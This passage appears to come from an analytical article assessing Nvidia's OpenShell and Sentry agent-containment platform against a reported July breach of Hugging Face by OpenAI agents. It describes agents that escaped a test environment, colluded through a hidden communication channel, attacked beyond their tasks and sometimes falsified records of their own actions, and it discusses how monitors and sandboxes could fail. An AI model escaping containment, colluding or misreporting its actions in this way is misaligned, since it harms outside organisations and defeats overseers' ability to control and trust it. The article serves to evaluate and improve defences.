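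Sentry looks much more like a product than a standard. It could still become a standard if Nvidia published Sentry's code and another chipmaker adapted it, but customers would then have one less reason to buy Nvidia's BlueField.

### The risk of sharing one supplier's mistakes

Kerravala regards the 2025 flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit as a risk to the whole industry, and OpenShell could become a similar weak point. If SAP, ServiceNow and Perplexity all use OpenShell to contain their agents, an attacker who finds a way out of it may be able to attack the customers of all three.

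Nvidia responds that anyone can inspect the code that enforces the rules. This is an advantage over a private sandbox, because a bank can hire a security firm to look for vulnerabilities without Nvidia's permission. But the Container Toolkit is also open source, and Nvidia invites outsiders to submit patches to it, yet it still contained the flaw. A skilled reviewer has to spend weeks reading the code, and most customers will assume that someone else has done so. The missing audits therefore matter more than the licence.

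The argument also applies only to OpenShell. The bank would have to take Sentry largely on trust, even though it is the layer that is supposed to keep working when OpenShell fails. The two run on separate chips, so one bug is unlikely to disable both, but engineers at the same company could build the same wrong assumption into both. A cautious bank might also want monitoring from another company, such as CrowdStrike.

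### The purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face, one of its partners. Euronews' *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* (2026) reported the agreement on 3 September, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that Nvidia had confirmed the price. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a program to keep its employees.

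The deal wouldn't change OpenShell's licence. It matters because the argument that users stay independent relies heavily on their freedom to choose a model, and many companies find and download open models on Hugging Face. If the deal went through, a customer could get its model, sandbox and chips from one group of companies.

The US Justice Department has a similar concern and is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Hess (2026) adds in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the review is running alongside a years-long antitrust investigation of Nvidia's wider practices.

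Under the proposal, Hugging Face would stay independent and wouldn't favor Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. Gradual favoritism would be harder to detect than an outright ban on rivals. For example, the site could make models easier to run on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's by offering better instructions for Nvidia's chips or testing models on them first.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. Huang had left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December, but Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that the upheaval had not derailed the plan.

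## Whether the platform can block AI attacks on corporate networks

The platform can stop an AI attack on a company's network if the attacking agents are running inside the platform, but it can do very little about agents running anywhere else. A lab or business can therefore use OpenShell and Sentry to keep its own agents from breaking into other systems, but it needs other products to protect its network from outside agents. Much of the coverage treated containment and network defense as the same job, which was easy to do because the July breach of Hugging Face resulted from another company's failure to contain its agents.

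### One agent, two companies

Suppose the retailer's reporting agent is trying to locate 400 late parcels, but the delivery company's tracking service doesn't accept that many queries, so the agent looks for another way into the company's computers. If the retailer runs the agent in OpenShell, the supervisor blocks every request that the policy doesn't allow. The delivery company is safe from this agent, even though it has installed nothing and may never hear about the attempt.

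Now suppose the delivery company has installed OpenShell around the agents that plan its drivers' routes, and the retailer runs its agent without a sandbox. The retailer's agent sends its requests directly to the delivery company's servers, so OpenShell doesn't check them. The delivery company has to rely on its firewall and whoever reads the alerts to stop the intruder.

So the delivery company's protection from the retailer's agent depends on what the retailer installs. The delivery company could require the retailer to use OpenShell as a condition of doing business, but it can't impose that condition on a criminal, who has no reason to restrain agents he has sent to steal.

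A partial exception is an attack in which an outsider plants instructions for one of the delivery company's own agents. OpenShell would then limit what the hijacked agent could reach, but it does nothing about an intruder who doesn't use the company's agents.

Nvidia's security page describes OpenShell as a way for a company to govern its own agents, and separately discusses using AI to detect threats in large volumes of data. This distinction is easier to miss in a headline such as *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026). The article describes the October version as a way for businesses to monitor, secure and control AI agents, but readers have to infer that the boundaries apply only to the agents of the business that sets them.

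Containment could still protect many networks, because a few labs test most of the strongest models. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's recent incidents, including a breach of an Australian government system and attempts on dozens of American government and university websites, all happened when its models escaped test environments that were supposed to be secure. Better containment at OpenAI might have protected all of those organizations, which could not have contained the models themselves.

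### What happened to Hugging Face, in numbers

The intruders got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. As of the disclosure on 16 July, it was still investigating whether they had accessed any customer's data.

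About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. Boitano, the Nvidia vice president who presented the platform to reporters, spoke of far more agents, over 17,000.

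| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the evaluation | METR |
| About 1,200 | Agents that got in contact with one another, though OpenAI meant to isolate them | METR |
| About 700 | Agents, among those 1,200, that joined the attack | METR |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files the agents exchanged | METR |
| More than 17,000 | Recorded events in the log of the attackers' actions | Hugging Face |
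| More than 17,000 | Agents | Boitano |

Most likely, someone at Nvidia mistook Hugging Face's count of events for a count of agents. An event is a single log entry, and one agent can produce many. If the log covered all 700 attackers, it would average about 24 events for each. Boitano might instead have meant some other count, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but most of those never joined the attack. METR published its figures a month before Nvidia's launch.

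METR's numbers are also estimates. The investigators write that their data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that the volume of material forced them to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though the agents were often unreliable. Even a large error in the count of 700 would leave it well short of 17,000. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments.

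The error doesn't affect whether the platform could have stopped the breach, but it suggests Nvidia had not studied the incident very closely before telling reporters what would have prevented it.

### Boitano's claim and its condition

Some reports made Boitano's claim stronger than it was. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that "From what we know", the platform "could have stopped the breach" if leading labs had been using it "early on" to evaluate their models. The Straits Times opens its report by saying that Nvidia's system "would have prevented" the breach, and Kobie also uses "would have" before quoting Boitano.

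The condition places the platform at OpenAI, where the agents ran. Boitano's claim is only about containing them there, not about whether Hugging Face could have protected itself by installing the platform. That claim is plausible, because OpenShell denies access by default and the agents reached systems that nobody had meant them to reach. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, which is good evidence for Nvidia's argument that the limits have to be independent of the model.

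METR's findings also support keeping records where the agents can't change them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent falsified part of the account of its own actions, always on a small scale. Nvidia designed Sentry to keep its records on a separate chip.

The claim has three weaknesses, and the simplest is timing. OpenAI could have used OpenShell in July, although it was still a preview, but Nvidia didn't announce Sentry until September. No lab could have been using the whole platform "early on", so Boitano's claim about July can only apply to OpenShell, or to a hypothetical case in which Nvidia had finished Sentry sooner.

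A bigger problem is hindsight, because anyone who has read about a breach can write a policy that would have blocked it. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, but its precautions had a gap it didn't know about. OpenShell would have helped if its default rules had closed that gap or if the policy prover had detected it. But an evaluation needs some connections to work, and people at OpenAI would have had to choose which ones to allow without knowing what the agents would do with them. The prover could have compared those connections with a ceiling on permitted access, but the same people would have set that ceiling.

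Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar point to the Associated Press. He called the platform a "step in the right direction" and said he had long argued for using traditional cybersecurity ideas to control agents. But he asked what a good policy would be, since an agent needs real access to be useful and it is hard to give it only the minimum. Boitano had told reporters that OpenShell lets developers formally verify that an agent has enough authority for its job "and no more", but the prover cannot determine how much authority the job needs.

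The third weakness concerns Sentry's AI classifiers, which look for agents that drift from their assigned task. The agents in this evaluation had been told to hack inside a test environment, so attempted break-ins were part of their task, and a classifier would have had to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. Hugging Face had a similar problem when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. A fixed rule about which addresses an agent may contact avoids this problem, and I expect such rules to do more good in a hacking evaluation than a classifier.

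### What anyone has tested

Niels Provos, a security engineer who wrote an early tool for limiting which operating system functions a program can use, thinks controls of this kind can work. The idea is much older than AI agents, which counts in Nvidia's favor. But his view is about this type of control in general, and a particular product can still have bugs or a carelessly written policy.

Nvidia's launch materials contained no independent test of the breach claim or of the claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, and nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026. Red Hat's experiment with Anthropic's worker showed that the two could work together, but no agent in it was trying to escape. METR studied how OpenAI's agents behaved but did not investigate OpenAI's planned fixes, so its findings don't show whether Nvidia's platform works either. The "up to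 20x" in Nvidia's December release refers to speed, not containment.

Quarantining agents within milliseconds may matter less than it seems to. According to METR's timeline, the agents set up their main communication channel on the evening of 8 July and began the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. More than 50 agents were using the channel within hours of the first message. OpenAI therefore had more than two days to notice that agents it meant to isolate were talking to each other. A watchdog that took a minute to quarantine them would have been fast enough, provided it detected their communication.

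Verma (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. She writes that labs moved quickly to lock things down after the summer's escapes, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Speed matters more in other cases, such as when an agent is about to delete a database. Even then, the useful measurement starts when the agent first does something wrong, while Nvidia's figure seems to start after Sentry has found the agent suspicious.

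### Who does the second job

Hugging Face's response shows what it takes to defend a network against somebody else's agents. Its monitoring system used a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company then shut the intruders out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It used AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

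Hugging Face took longer to detect the attack than to analyze it. The intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, and the following Thursday the company wrote that it had detected them "earlier this week". The attack was probably winding down by the time the company detected it. The improvements it listed included alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

At that point Hugging Face still didn't know which model the attacker had used. Defenders usually don't know this, and they can't assume the attacker's model has any restrictions.

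Several of Nvidia's partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Cloudflare, Cisco and TrendAI, sell products for blocking AI attacks on corporate networks. They all did so before Nvidia launched its platform, and a company can buy their products without it. Nvidia mostly describes these partners using its technology to control a customer's own agents. The same was true in March, when VentureBeat sorted security products for agents into layers. It listed CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto's identity products as ways to control the privileges of a customer's own agents, and it marked some products as fitting Nvidia's wider reference architecture without being tied to the launch of OpenShell. A customer who sees CrowdStrike on Nvidia's partner list therefore still has to check which CrowdStrike product is meant and whether it watches the customer's own agents or an attacker's.

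The Open Secure AI Alliance deals more directly with network defense than the platform does. Nvidia wants its contributions to speed up the development of new cybersecurity tools, and the Hugging Face case is a good argument for that work. After the commercial models refused to help, Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This also kept the attackers' data and the credentials in it inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

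OpenShell could support defenders by sandboxing the agents they use to analyze attacks. Such an agent reads text written by the attacker, which might include instructions meant for it, so running it in a sandbox is sensible. The sandbox would protect the investigation, but defenders would still need other products to deal with the intruder.

### What a fair test would measure

In a test of containment, ordinary administrators who don't know what the agents will try should write the policies. Otherwise the test would have the same hindsight problem as Boitano's claim. Testers independent of Nvidia should then give capable agents long tasks in a closed copy of a company's network and count how often an agent reaches something the administrators meant to put off limits.

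METR's findings suggest that some of the test tasks should be impossible, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually ones that OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. They also suggest that the testers should run hundreds of agents at once, because the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone. A one-hour trial of a single agent on an easy task would prove very little.

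The test should also compare OpenShell with a carefully configured ordinary sandbox. If the ordinary sandbox stopped 95% of the escapes and OpenShell stopped 96%, a company might not bother to switch. Once Nvidia releases Sentry, running OpenShell with and without it would show what the extra chip contributes. The testers should also record how much legitimate work the agents finished, because a sandbox that blocked everything would stop every escape but be useless. For Sentry, they would need to measure the time from an agent's first forbidden act to its quarantine, count the agents quarantined that had broken no rules, and check whether the records matched what the agents had done.

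To test network defense, one team would attack a practice network with agents it chose and ran on its own machines. The defenders would have no control over the restrictions on those agents. The attack should run through a weekend. The test would measure the share of intrusions the defenders detected, how long detection took, how far the intruders had got by then, and how many false alarms the staff had to handle.

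OpenShell would probably make little difference to the result of that second test, except where the attackers targeted the defenders' own agents. It is meant to contain the agents a company runs, not to keep out an attacker's, so this wouldn't be a flaw in it.
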